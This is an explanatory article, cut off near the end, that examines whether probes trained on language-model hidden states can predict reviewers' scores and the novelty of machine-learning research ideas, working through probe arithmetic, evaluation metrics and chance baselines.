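# Whether the internal representations of a language model reveal if an idea is good

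## What does it mean to read an idea's quality from hidden states?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Its intermediate calculations produce long lists of numbers called hidden states, which anyone with access to the model's files can record. For about a decade, researchers have trained small classifiers, called probes, on hidden states to find out what information they contain. Researchers first looked for information about grammar, and later for properties such as truthfulness and writing quality.

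To test whether a probe can read an idea's quality, a researcher feeds a model a paper's abstract, records the hidden states, and checks whether the probe can predict human reviewers' score. Xu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Good Idea or Not, Representation of LLM Could Tell*, tried this with manuscripts from a machine-learning conference. Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, did something similar for the novelty of machine-learning ideas. Only these two studies probe research ideas directly. The rest of the evidence comes from probes that grade essays, compare pieces of writing, or predict whether a model's own answer to a question will be correct.

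### From text to hidden states

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291. For each identifier, the model looks up a list of numbers it learned during training. From then on, it handles the text as one list per token.

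The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. An attention module moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network (usually abbreviated MLP) transforms each token's list separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the result as a running sum, because each part adds its output to what is already there:

h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attention_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

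Here h_0 is the list from the lookup and h_ℓ is the token's hidden state after layer ℓ. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the starting list for "bat" may include features of both the animal and the sports equipment. After attention brings in information from an earlier "baseball", the animal features may drop away.

Llama-2-7B, an open model that several of these experiments use, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states has 4,096 numbers. An abstract of 300 tokens therefore yields 9,600 hidden states, or nearly 40 million numbers. Researchers usually train a probe on only the last token's hidden state at a single layer.

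In models of this type, a token can draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the entire text. Xu and colleagues therefore use it to represent the whole manuscript. They caution that over a full-length paper, this state may become diluted and lose details that matter for judging the idea. As an alternative, they take the hidden state of the last token in each section and join these states end to end.

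A hidden state depends on the task given to the model as well as on the text. In *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) used probes to grade student essays. They placed a request to evaluate the essay after the essay, so that the last token came after the request. The probes lost the most accuracy when the model was given only the essay, without this request or the original essay question.

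### What a probe computes

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of probing, defines a probe as a function from a model's hidden state at some layer to a property that the experimenter has chosen in advance. The experimenter supplies labelled examples and fits the function to them, leaving the language model unchanged.

The simplest version is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

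score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

If the label is a quantity, such as the average of the reviewers' scores, the probe can stop there; this is regression. If the label is yes or no, a logistic function squeezes the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Suppose a model has hidden states of only two numbers, and suppose experts have sorted four ideas into good and bad.

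| Idea | Hidden state | Experts' label | 2h₁ + h₂ − 5.5 | Probability of "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | good | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| B | (2, 3) | good | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| C | (1, 2) | bad | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| D | (1, 0) | bad | −3.5 | 0.03 |

The weights, (2, 1), are the average hidden state of the good ideas, (3, 2), minus that of the bad ideas, (1, 1). The constant, −5.5, makes the score zero halfway between the two averages. A fifth idea with the hidden state (2, 1) would score −0.5, which the logistic function turns into a 0.38 probability of being good, so the probe would rate the idea as more likely to be bad than good.

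The weights (2, 1) also describe a line through the space of hidden states, which researchers call a direction. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) find their direction by the same subtraction, comparing questions that a model went on to answer correctly with questions it got wrong. They rescale the weights and leave out the logistic step because they only need to know how far along the line each question falls.

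The arithmetic doesn't determine what h₁ represents. h₁ might track the strength of an argument or the length of the abstract, and the weights would be the same either way.

There are other ways to find weights. Schopf and colleagues use logistic regression, which adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. Chi and colleagues use ridge regression, which has an exact solution:

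w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Each row of X holds the numbers from the model for one essay, y holds the human scores, I is the identity matrix, and λ (0.01 in their case) keeps the weights small so that no single number dominates. The probe of Xu and colleagues is a small nonlinear neural network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units.

A more flexible probe can catch patterns that a weighted sum misses, but its success is harder to interpret. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) points out that a large probe may itself learn the task, so that its success reflects its own training more than anything the language model computed. Belinkov describes a check for this that Hewitt and Liang devised in 2019, which retrains the probe on randomly shuffled labels and measures how much worse it does. Linear probes usually did far worse on the random labels, as they should, but non-linear ones often did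 nearly as well, which suggests that they had been memorising. For essays, the extra flexibility didn't help, since linear probes beat non-linear ones on every model that Chi and colleagues compared.

### Training, testing and picking a layer

A probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any set of labels on a few hundred examples, even random ones. Its accuracy on its training examples is therefore almost worthless as evidence. The standard procedure, which *Conditional probing* (2021) sets out formally, is to fit the weights on a training set and measure performance on a separate test set. When data are scarce, researchers use cross-validation, in which they split the data into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once.

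The choice of layer needs the same care and is easier to get wrong. Chi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each attention head, one of the parallel units inside an attention module. Llama-2-7B has 32 heads in each of 32 layers, so they trained 1,024 probes, and the published figures come from whichever head did best on the test set. If you toss 1,024 fair coins ten times each, on average one will land heads every time. The attention heads' results were clearly not all chance, since most of them separated strong essays from weak ones, but the best of 1,024 will still look better than it would on fresh essays. Chi and colleagues also warn that their comparison with earlier grading systems does not show that the probes are superior.

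Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing the layer through cross-validation on 10,000 trivia questions, which they kept out of every later test. Early layers did poorly. Performance rose until about the middle of the model and then levelled off, and the best layer was usually in the second half. Schopf and colleagues always use the last layer, partly because common software makes it the easiest to extract. This keeps them from picking a layer that scores well only by chance, though an earlier layer might have worked better.

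### The metrics

Different studies report different measures of success, and a 0.4 on one can be more impressive than a 0.7 on another.

Xu and colleagues use **Spearman correlation**, which compares two rankings. Suppose reviewers give four ideas average scores of 8, 6, 5 and 3, and a probe predicts 7.1, 5.0, 5.6 and 4.2. The probe swaps the middle two. With n ideas, no ties, and d the difference between an idea's two ranks, the formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), which here gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A perfect match gives 1 and a full reversal gives −1. Only the order counts, so a probe that rated every idea three points too low could still get a perfect 1.

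**AUROC** applies where the label is yes or no. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives two good ideas 0.9 and 0.4, and two bad ones 0.6 and 0.2. The good idea scores higher in three of the four possible good-bad pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose AUROC because it doesn't require picking a cutoff between "will be right" and "will be wrong".

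**Pairwise accuracy** is similar, except that the pairs come with the data, and human readers have already chosen the text they prefer in each pair. If the probe gives the preferred text the higher score in seven pairs out of ten, its pairwise accuracy is 70%. Guessing again gives 50%. *JudgeBreak*, a benchmark that compares probes with other automatic judges of text, reports its results this way.

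**Macro-F1** measures how well a classifier sorts cases into several classes, and is especially useful when some classes are rare. For each class, precision is the share of the cases put into it that belong there, and recall is the share of the cases belonging there that the classifier found. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose eight of ten ideas have medium novelty and two have high novelty. A classifier that labels all ten medium is right 80% of the time, but its F1 is 0.89 for medium and 0 for high, so its macro-F1, the plain average of the two, is 0.44. Schopf and colleagues sort ideas into five classes of novelty and multiply macro-F1 by 100. On that scale, uniform random guessing among five classes would score about 20 at most.

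### What "good" means

A probe learns whatever its labels record, and studies that all seem to be about quality record different things.

In the work on research ideas, a good idea is one that experts rated highly. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), specialists in language technology rated proposals on an overall scale from 1 to 10. Most of the steps refer to the major AI conferences, with a 5 just below the threshold for acceptance and a 6 just above it. A rating like this is a forecast of what other reviewers would think. It can also reflect the execution as well as the idea. Xu and colleagues note that a paper with an interesting idea may get a low mark for correctness because of flawed experiments, and they use the reviewers' overall score as their label. Schopf and colleagues also use expert ratings, but only of novelty, which doesn't establish that an idea is good.

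"Good" can also mean that an idea succeeds when tried. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes methods from published research and has a model rewrite each one as if it were newly proposed. The aim is to forecast an idea's success from its description. Reviewers' enthusiasm is at best an indirect guide to that outcome, because a proposal they like can still fail when tested.

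The third meaning, the correctness of a factual answer, is the narrowest and has the cleanest labels. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues ask a model which country the city of Hungerford is in and compare its reply with the known answer. This kind of correctness has the least to do with ideas, though, so a probe that detects it may be useless for judging a research proposal.

### Before what?

Reports of probing often stress that the signal is there before the model has stated anything. That can refer to two rather different moments.

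In one kind of experiment, the model judges someone else's work, and a probe reads its hidden states before it gives a verdict. The label is the experts' score for the idea, so it is the same whichever model is used. Schopf and colleagues let the model reason in text first and take the hidden state at the last token of this thinking phase. For Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, the phase averaged 742 tokens, so the model can already have written a good deal of analysis by then. Xu and colleagues use only the hidden states from reading the manuscript, before the model writes anything.

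In the other kind, the model is about to answer a question itself. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues record the hidden state at the question's final token, before the model produces any of its answer. The label depends on both the model and the question, since one model may get Hungerford right and another may not. A probe of this sort predicts whether the model will answer correctly, so its success would not show that the model can recognise quality in what other people write.

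Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, a preprint on how to interpret such experiments, adds a caution that applies to both. A recording made before the visible response may still come after the model's calculations have in effect settled what that response will be. Layers also don't measure time the way a brain recording does, so a signal that appears at layer 15 marks a stage of the calculation and gives no evidence of a moment of decision.

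### Decoded, used, known

If a probe does well on a clean test set, we can conclude at least that the information can be decoded from the hidden states. Sion observes that the input fixes the hidden states of a deterministic model, so they cannot contain anything about an idea beyond what follows from the text and the model's weights. The probe therefore measures how accessible the model's processing has made the information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between whether information is present, whether a weighted sum can extract it, and how complex a probe must be to extract it. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes recovered a good deal of information even from models with randomised weights, so a score above chance does not by itself show that the model learned anything about the property.

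Saying that the model uses the information when it produces its output is a stronger claim than saying the information can be decoded. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats use as a separate question that decoding does not answer, and *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes the same point in its title. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to interfere with the model, for instance by removing the information and checking whether the output changes.

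A model's hidden states can contain information about the correct answer even when the model gives a wrong one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked only at trials where a model had written the wrong answer, and trained a linear probe on the final layer to predict the right one. In one condition the probe succeeded 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would pick. The first probe was right more often than the model, and the second often predicted the model's choice with over 90% accuracy. Both probes used the same hidden states, but they sometimes predicted different answers.

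Schopf and colleagues, writing about novelty, describe such cases as ones in which models "know" the answer but fail to say it, and they call what their probe extracts a latent belief. Philosophers have asked what would justify such language. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that internal representations drive the behaviour of language models in at least some cases. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes conditions that an internal state must meet to count as a belief. It also quotes the opposing view that a bare language model does not really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. The usual case for ascribing beliefs to these models is that they represent features of the world and use those representations to produce text. On that account, saying that a model knows something implies that it uses the relevant representation,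 and accurate decoding cannot establish either the knowledge or the use.

With research ideas, some of the judgement in the probe's output may also come from the experts rather than the model. The probe was trained on the experts' scores, and the model may never have been trained on examples of how they apply their scale.

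## Can a probe predict how reviewers score a paper?

A probe can predict reviewers' scores modestly well. Xu and colleagues trained a probe on the abstracts of machine-learning papers, and its ranking of new papers had a Spearman correlation of between 0.28 and 0.39 with the reviewers' ranking. GPT-3.5 did much worse when asked to score papers from their titles and abstracts. Xu and colleagues also claimed that the probe could outdo a human reviewer on one test and that 86.8% of its scores were close to the reviewers', but these bolder claims rest on comparisons that make the probe look better than it is.

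### The experiment

Xu and colleagues gathered 3,795 manuscripts from the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews, even those of rejected papers. Several reviewers had scored each manuscript for overall quality, and the probe was used to predict the average of those scores.

Most of the experiments used only the abstract, which Xu and colleagues fed to Llama-2-7B. They preferred this model to its successor, Llama-3, because a newer model might have encountered the ICLR 2023 papers during its training. They trained the probe on the last token's hidden state at one layer, adjusting its weights to make this error as small as possible:

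error = (1/n) Σ (predicted score − reviewers' average)²

Because of the squaring, missing one paper by two points costs as much as missing four papers by one point each.

Xu and colleagues divided the papers in an unusual way. Reviewers often disagree, and the researchers reasoned that a probe would learn the reviewers' standard more easily from papers where reviewers agreed. They therefore sorted the papers by the variance of their scores, trained the probe on those with the most agreement, and tested it on the rest. They did this with all 3,795 papers and again with a high-agreement set of 1,901. Training on 30% of the papers meant using about 1,140 from the full set and about 570 from the high-agreement set.

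Some of the probe's predictions were very close to the reviewers' average scores. A paper on pretraining models for control tasks averaged 7.50, and the probe predicted 7.22. For a paper on classifying encrypted data, the average was 1.50 and the prediction was 1.61. Other predictions were far off. The probe predicted 4.80 for a comparison of two kinds of vision model that averaged 2.50, and 5.21 for a paper on causal models that averaged 7.33.

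### How well the probe did

The table gives the Spearman correlations with reviewers' scores when 30% of the papers went into training.

| Method | High-agreement set | All papers |
|---|---|---|
| One human reviewer | 0.765 | 0.329 |
| Probe on Llama-2-7B | 0.388 | 0.337 |
| Probe on SciBERT | 0.331 | 0.258 |
| Probe on BERT | 0.252 | 0.233 |
| Baichuan-2-7B, fine-tuned to write scores | 0.205 | 0.187 |
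| GPT-3.5, asked for a score | 0.138 | 0.072 |
| RePE, with a prompt | 0.099 | 0.088 |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned to write scores | 0.082 | 0.069 |

If the scores follow roughly a bell curve, a correlation of 0.388 means that the probe puts the better-rated of two random papers first about 63% of the time. A correlation of 0.337 corresponds to about 61%, and GPT-3.5's 0.072 to about 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

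The two rows for Llama-2-7B compare a probe with fine-tuning, which means training the model itself further, in this case on papers with known scores, until it writes out a score when given an abstract. Both methods started from the same model and used the same training papers, but the probe did far better. Xu and colleagues suggest that there were too few papers for fine-tuning and that language models handle digits poorly. They couldn't fine-tune GPT-3.5, so they only instructed it to give a number from 1 to 10. When they added a few examples, it repeated the most frequent scores among them. These were weak attempts at getting a model to state a score, so we can't tell from the table whether probing is better than asking.

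RePE, a method that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, doesn't use the reviewers' scores. The version tested here finds the direction along which the hidden states vary the most, and that direction was almost unrelated to the reviewers' ranking. The probe therefore picks up something other than the main difference between the abstracts' hidden states, and it needs the reviewers' scores to find it.

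### Which layer, and which tokens?

Xu and colleagues trained a probe at each of 31 layers and reported the one with the highest correlation. The best layer was different in every setting:

| Setting | Best layer (of 32) | Correlation there | Correlation at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-agreement set, 5% for training | 13 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| High-agreement set, 30% for training | 24 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
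| All papers, 5% for training | 32 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| All papers, 30% for training | 29 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

They recommend the last third of the model. Their theory is that those layers retain rich meaning and are abstract enough for a judgement, while the very last layer is too specialised in producing the next word. There is little evidence that any particular layers work best. In the high-agreement set with 30% for training, the correlation rose from 0.19 in layer 2 to 0.33 by layer 11, then varied between 0.30 and 0.39 without a clear peak. With about 1,330 test papers, chance can move a correlation of this size by nearly 0.05 in either direction, which is enough to explain most of that variation.

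Xu and colleagues probably chose the layer after seeing the test results, which would make their published correlations somewhat too high. They write that they used results on the training set for model selection, but the correlations in their main table match the highest values in their layer-by-layer charts of test results in all four settings. A layer chosen on the training papers would be very unlikely to come out best on the test papers every time.

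This matters little, since always using the last layer would have lowered the results by at most about 0.03. Baichuan-2-7B, a model of similar size that they tested as a check, gave results in the same range, with its best layers reaching about 0.37 on the high-agreement set and 0.30 on all papers. The basic finding, that a probe can predict something about reviewers' scores from an abstract, doesn't depend on choosing the best layer or on one particular model.

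The choice of tokens made a bigger difference. The following results are for all papers, again with 30% for training.

| What the probe received | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Abstract, last token | 0.337 |
| Abstract, middle and last tokens | 0.277 |
| Full text, last token of each equal-length segment | 0.260 |
| Full text, last token of each section | 0.382 |

Adding the middle token made the predictions worse, which Xu and colleagues attribute to redundant information. It also doubles the probe's input from 4,096 numbers to 8,192 without adding any training papers, so the probe can more easily fit chance patterns in the training set. Cutting the full text into equal segments did worse still, probably because many segments stop in the middle of a sentence. Cutting it at section boundaries gave the best result.

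That last result strengthens the case that a probe can predict scores, but makes it harder to claim that the probe measures the quality of ideas. A paper's full text also contains its experiments, its comparisons with earlier methods and much else that reviewers reward. Abstracts have the same problem to a lesser degree. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) also predicts ICLR review scores from text, and found that the title and abstract together gave better predictions than the research hypothesis alone, which is the closest thing in that comparison to a bare idea.

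The full text may also reveal the outcome. Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) warn in *PaperScorer* that the final version of an accepted paper can reveal the decision through its formatting or through the authors' names, which submissions under review leave out. They removed these clues from their data. Xu and colleagues don't describe a similar step, so some of the gain from 0.337 to 0.382 could come from recognising papers that had already been accepted.

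### Did the probe beat a human reviewer?

When 30% of the full set of papers was used for training, the probe's correlation was 0.337 and the human reviewer's was 0.329. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the method could work in real reviewing. But the difference of 0.008 is far smaller than the variation expected from chance. Even calling the two equal would be misleading, because the human figure is artificially low.

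One reason is that the papers with the most agreement go into the training set, which leaves the contested ones for the test. A single reviewer is a poor guide to the others on papers where the reviewers disagree. In the study, the human correlation fell from 0.417 with 5% of the papers removed for training to 0.329 with 30% removed, because the test contained fewer of the papers on which reviewers agreed.

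The other reason is that the human and the probe are measured against different targets. Xu and colleagues compare the probe's prediction with the average of all the reviewers' scores. For the human figure, they draw one reviewer at random and compare that reviewer's score with the others' scores. Suppose four reviewers give a paper 8, 4, 4 and 4. The probe's target is 5. But if they draw the reviewer who gave the 8, the other three average 4, so an unusually high score is paired with an unusually low target.

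This happens with any set of scores. Let m be the average of k reviewers and d the distance between the chosen reviewer's score and m. Then:

chosen reviewer = m + d

average of the others = m − d/(k − 1)

Contested papers have a large d, which moves the two numbers further apart. This doesn't affect the probe's target, m. Contested papers are still harder for the probe, because a wide range of scores often averages out to something in the middle, which leaves less to rank. When Xu and colleagues trained on 90% of all papers and tested on the most contested tenth, the correlation at the last layer dropped to 0.20. Both the narrower range of averages and the larger d lower the human figure.

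The fairest comparison in the study is probably the one that uses 5% of the papers for training, because the test set then includes nearly all of them. In that comparison, the human reviewer reached 0.417 and the probe 0.278. The probe was trained on only about 190 papers, so its result understates how well it could do with more data. Still, none of the probe's results on abstracts from the full set came close to 0.417.

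The choice of layer weakens the claim further. With 30% of the data used for training, only layer 29 of the 31 layers clearly beat the human figure of 0.329. The last layer roughly matched the human figure, and the other 29 were below it. No layer of Baichuan-2-7B beat it. The full-text probe's 0.382 is a more convincing lead, but the human figure is artificially low here too, and the probe may benefit from the clues in accepted papers.

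In the high-agreement set, the human reviewer's 0.765 is about twice the probe's 0.388. This comparison unfairly favors the human reviewer, because Xu and colleagues chose those papers for having reviewers who agreed.

### Is being within two points good?

Xu and colleagues report that, in the high-agreement set, 86.8% of the probe's scores were within two points of the reviewers' average. To judge this figure, we need to know what percentage would be within two points if every paper were given the same score.

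That depends on how much the papers' scores vary. In its data description, the study lists the overall quality of the high-agreement set as 5.52 ± 0.61. If 0.61 were the standard deviation of the papers' average scores, guessing 5.52 every time would be within two points for about 99.9% of papers, and the probe would do much worse than that guess.

The ±0.61 is probably the typical disagreement among the reviewers of a single paper, which should be low in a set chosen for agreement. It is almost certainly not the spread of average scores across papers, because Xu and colleagues' breakdown by research area gives those averages a standard deviation of about 1.4. The areas in that breakdown add up to 1,807 papers with an overall average of 5.53, which matches the high-agreement set after removing 5% for training.

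With a standard deviation of 1.4 and a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the constant guess does almost as well as the probe:

| | Within 0.5 points | Within 1 point | Within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 28.1% | 50.9% | 86.8% |
| The same score for every paper (estimate) | about 27% | about 52% | about 84% |

The estimates depend slightly on the exact shape of the distribution, and Xu and colleagues note that reviewers gave more very high and very low scores than the probe did. But the comparison still removes most of the support for the original claim. Even a probe with a correlation of 0.39 and ideally scaled predictions would get only about 87% of them within two points, so this measure can hardly distinguish a useful probe from a constant.

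The correlations don't have this weakness, because guessing the same score for every paper doesn't rank them. *Paper Circle* (2026) had several open models score 50 papers from ICLR 2024. Their errors in points were moderate on several dimensions, but their correlations with the human scores were generally below 0.25.

Xu and colleagues also compare the prediction with whichever reviewer's score is nearest to it. When the probe was trained on 5% of the data, its correlation on this measure was 0.547 in the high-agreement set and 0.646 on all papers. They interpret the higher figure as skill at mirroring the most similar reviewer. I think the simpler explanation is that when reviewers disagree, their scores are spread out, so almost any prediction is likely to be near one of them. If three reviewers give 3, 5 and 8, a probe can predict 3.2, 5.1 or 7.8 and look accurate each time. SciBERT got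 0.638 on the same test, so the measure does little to separate good probes from mediocre ones.

### What SciBERT's result implies

SciBERT, a 12-layer model from 2019 trained on scientific papers, is far smaller than Llama-2-7B and can't write a review. Xu and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on its hidden states, and the probe reached 85% of the larger model's correlation on the high-agreement set and 77% on all papers. It also beat every method in which a model wrote out a score.

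So most of what the probe can predict doesn't require a large language model. A hidden state that encodes an abstract's topic, its vocabulary and how polished it sounds might be enough. Llama-2-7B's early layers also suggest this, since the correlation was already 0.19 after two layers, about half the best value.

Llama-2-7B's lead over SciBERT on all papers, 0.079, is probably too large to be chance, although each model's figure comes from picking its best layer. The larger model may capture some aspects of research quality that SciBERT misses, or it may just represent style and topic in more detail. The signal SciBERT picks up may also be related to quality, because abstracts that report strong results use different words from those that report weak ones.

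The study lacks a baseline that uses no language model, and one would have helped. Konan and colleagues built one for a related task, predicting whether ICLR accepted a paper. Their baseline is a logistic regression on features such as the paper's length, the number of references to figures and the variety of its vocabulary. On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, it was right 61.1% of the time, while a language model they fine-tuned on the papers' text was right 66.0% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the baseline's improvement over guessing was about 70% of the language model's.

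Some of those features can be computed from an abstract. Having more sentences in the abstract was associated with acceptance, and having more words with rejection. A probe on hidden states could learn either pattern without using any information about the idea.

### Has anyone repeated it with newer models?

No one appears to have published a replication with a model from 2025 or 2026. Schopf and colleagues probe newer open models, but only for novelty. Other recent studies of review scores train the whole model or prompt it for a verdict. Their results give some idea of how predictable the scores are.

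The study closest in subject is by Konan and colleagues, who fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters to answer "Accept" or "Reject" when given a full paper without its authors' names. They used the relative probability of the two words as a score. On ICLR papers from 2025 and 2026, this score had a Spearman correlation of 0.47 with the reviewers' average ratings when the model was given text, and 0.48 when it was given images of the pages. Before fine-tuning, the text model's correlation was zero.

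These are higher than the probe's 0.337, but the tests are too different to compare directly. Konan and colleagues used full papers, didn't reserve the contested ones for testing, and balanced accepted and rejected papers, which probably spreads out the ratings and makes ranking easier. Fine-tuning also changes the model's hidden states, so their result doesn't show whether the original Qwen2.5 already represented what reviewers would like. A probe on the unchanged model could show that.

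*DeepReview* (2025) trained a model to write a detailed review before giving its ratings. The model's ratings had correlations with human ratings of 0.356 for ICLR 2024 and 0.405 for ICLR 2025. The prediction models in *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* picked the better-rated of two ICLR papers about 60% of the time, close to the 61% to 63% that the probe's correlations imply. These three different methods have broadly similar accuracy, which suggests that the text and the reviewers limit accuracy more than the use of hidden states does.

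The biggest change since 2024 is in how well models predict reviewers' scores when simply asked. On the papers that Konan and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 reached 0.37 from text and 0.40 from page images without training on the task. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could choose what to look at in each paper, reached 0.44. Even allowing for the easier test, GPT-3.5's 0.072 no longer represents how well models can predict a paper's scores. But the open models tested in *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) agreed little with the human reviewers and gave research ideas average scores between 7.56 and 8.98 out of 10.

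Xu and colleagues couldn't check whether accuracy drops over time, because all their papers came from one year. Konan and colleagues found that models trained on papers up to 2025 did poorly on papers from 2026, and they expect any such predictor to need regular retraining. Their best model was reliable for the papers that reviewers liked most and least, but every system they tested was close to chance in the middle of the ranking, where a conference would have the most use for a second opinion.

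## Can a probe tell whether an idea is new?

A probe may be able to detect novelty a little, but the result of the only study to try it is not clearly better than lucky guessing. Schopf and colleagues trained probes on nine open models to sort machine-learning ideas into five classes of novelty. The probes outscored every other method in the comparison, as well as much larger commercial models. But someone guessing only from how common each class was would also have beaten the commercial models and come close to most of the probes.

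### The ideas and their ratings

The ideas come from RINoBench, a benchmark that Schopf and Färber (2026) introduced in *Is this Idea Novel?*. Earlier collections held only about 50 ideas because paying experts to invent them and other experts to judge them is so expensive. Schopf and Färber instead used the public reviews of 6,410 submissions to ICLR 2022 and 2023, in which reviewers had rated the papers on two scales, "technical novelty and significance" and "empirical novelty and significance". They dropped every paper on which any two of these ratings differed by more than a point. For each of the remaining 3,535, they averaged all the ratings, then divided the range of averages into five intervals, numbered 1 to 5.

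A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, then condensed each paper into a short idea with a problem, an objective and a proposed solution. It also merged the reviewers' comments into one justification of the score. Schopf and Färber attached the titles and abstracts of related papers that the submission cited, about 25 per idea. They removed ideas with fewer than five related papers and those whose justification contained claims they couldn't trace to the idea or the related papers. This left 1,381 ideas, 1,104 for training and 277 for testing.

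| Class | Meaning | All ideas | Test ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything in the idea already exists | 75 | 15 |
| 2 | A minor variation on existing work | 299 | 60 |
| 3 | Known parts in a new combination or setting, or an incremental update | 436 | 87 |
| 4 | Has aspects that earlier work lacks | 403 | 81 |
| 5 | Absent from earlier work, and may open new directions | 168 | 34 |

These labels measure novelty only roughly. The reviewers rated novelty and significance together, so an original but unimportant idea may have a low score. Half of the label concerns empirical novelty, which depends partly on results that the short description leaves out.

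The reviewers also never used the five descriptions in the table. A paper is in class 1 because its average score fell in the lowest interval, though its reviewers may not have believed that everything in it already existed. A probe can learn the cutoffs from the training examples, but a model given only the descriptions has to take them literally, which puts it at a disadvantage however well it understands the idea.

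### How Think-Probe-Respond works

Schopf and colleagues call their method Think-Probe-Respond, after its three steps.

In the first step, an open model receives the idea, the related papers and the descriptions of the five classes, and is asked to write a short review of the idea's novelty. The prompt leaves out the class numbers because Schopf and colleagues worried that the model might choose a number early and then fit its reasoning to it. Some models, such as Qwen3, write out their reasoning by default, while the others, from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, are told to think step by step.

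In the second step, the software stops the model at the last token of this thinking phase and passes that token's last-layer hidden state to a logistic regression. The regression learns separate weights for each of five classes, computes a score for each class and picks the one with the highest score.

In the third step, the software adds the description of the chosen class to the model's text, and the model continues from there. If the probe picks class 2, the text describes the idea as a minor variation on existing work, and the model writes a response that justifies that description. The model cannot change the probe's choice, so the accuracy figures for Think-Probe-Respond measure only the probe's accuracy.

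Only the logistic regression needs training, and an ordinary processor can do it. Schopf and colleagues compared these probes with seven ways of prompting the same open models and with fine-tuning them on the same training ideas. On a 100-point scale, the probes' macro-F1 averaged 22.3, ranging from 20.0 for Qwen3-4B to 25.2 for Gemma-3-27B. On average, this was 22.3% higher than the best rival method for each model (the two figures match by coincidence), so the best rivals must have averaged about 18, roughly four points lower.

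### Models asked directly stay in the middle

Schopf and colleagues also asked six closed models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4) for a score from 1 to 5. The models' macro-F1 ranged from 15.1 for GPT-5.4 to 17.1 for Claude Opus 4.5.

The models mostly gave scores of 3 or 4. One idea, using neural networks to learn Green's functions (a tool for solving differential equations), was in class 1 because the approach was already known. Claude Opus 4.5 gave it a 3, describing it as a somewhat novel synthesis of well-established core components. An idea in class 5 linked disagreement among a group of models to how well they generalise. The same model gave it a 4, with the explanation that it built incrementally on existing concepts.

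Five of the six models had an F1 of zero on both class 1 and class 5. Schopf and colleagues write that the sixth, Gemini 3 Pro, sometimes got these classes right, but its scores are probably misprinted. Its printed class scores average 17.3, but its macro-F1, which should equal that average, is given as 15.3. If the class scores were printed one column too far to the left, the correct ones average exactly 15.3, and Gemini 3 Pro also has an F1 of zero on both classes.

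Schopf and Färber had found the same pattern in seven other models, including GPT-5, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. Their macro-F1 ranged from 9.5 to 17.2, and none correctly identified a single idea in class 1. Models do poorly on other tests of novelty too. *NovBench* (2026), a benchmark of novelty assessments for academic papers, found that current models had a limited understanding of scientific novelty. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* looked at research questions without methods or results, and found that models' judgements of novelty were inconsistent with experts' judgements.

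### What would a guesser score?

A macro-F1 of 22 means little until we know what someone would get without reading the ideas. Suppose a class makes up a share r of N ideas, and a guesser assigns each idea to that class with probability r. *MoVa* (2025), a study of how well models classify moral values, works out the expected result:

ideas that belong to the class = rN

ideas the guesser puts there = rN

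correct guesses = r × rN = r²N

precision = r²N / rN = r

recall = r²N / rN = r

F1 = 2 × r × r / (r + r) = r

The guesser's F1 on each class is therefore the class's share of the ideas. Since the five shares add up to 1:

macro-F1 = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + r₅) / 5 = 1/5

This is 20 on the 100-point scale. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that 20 is also the highest expected score for random guessing with five classes, and that random guessing reaches it only by choosing each class as often as it occurs. Choosing each class equally often would score about 18.5 on this test set.

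The probes' results look a lot like the guesser's, class by class:

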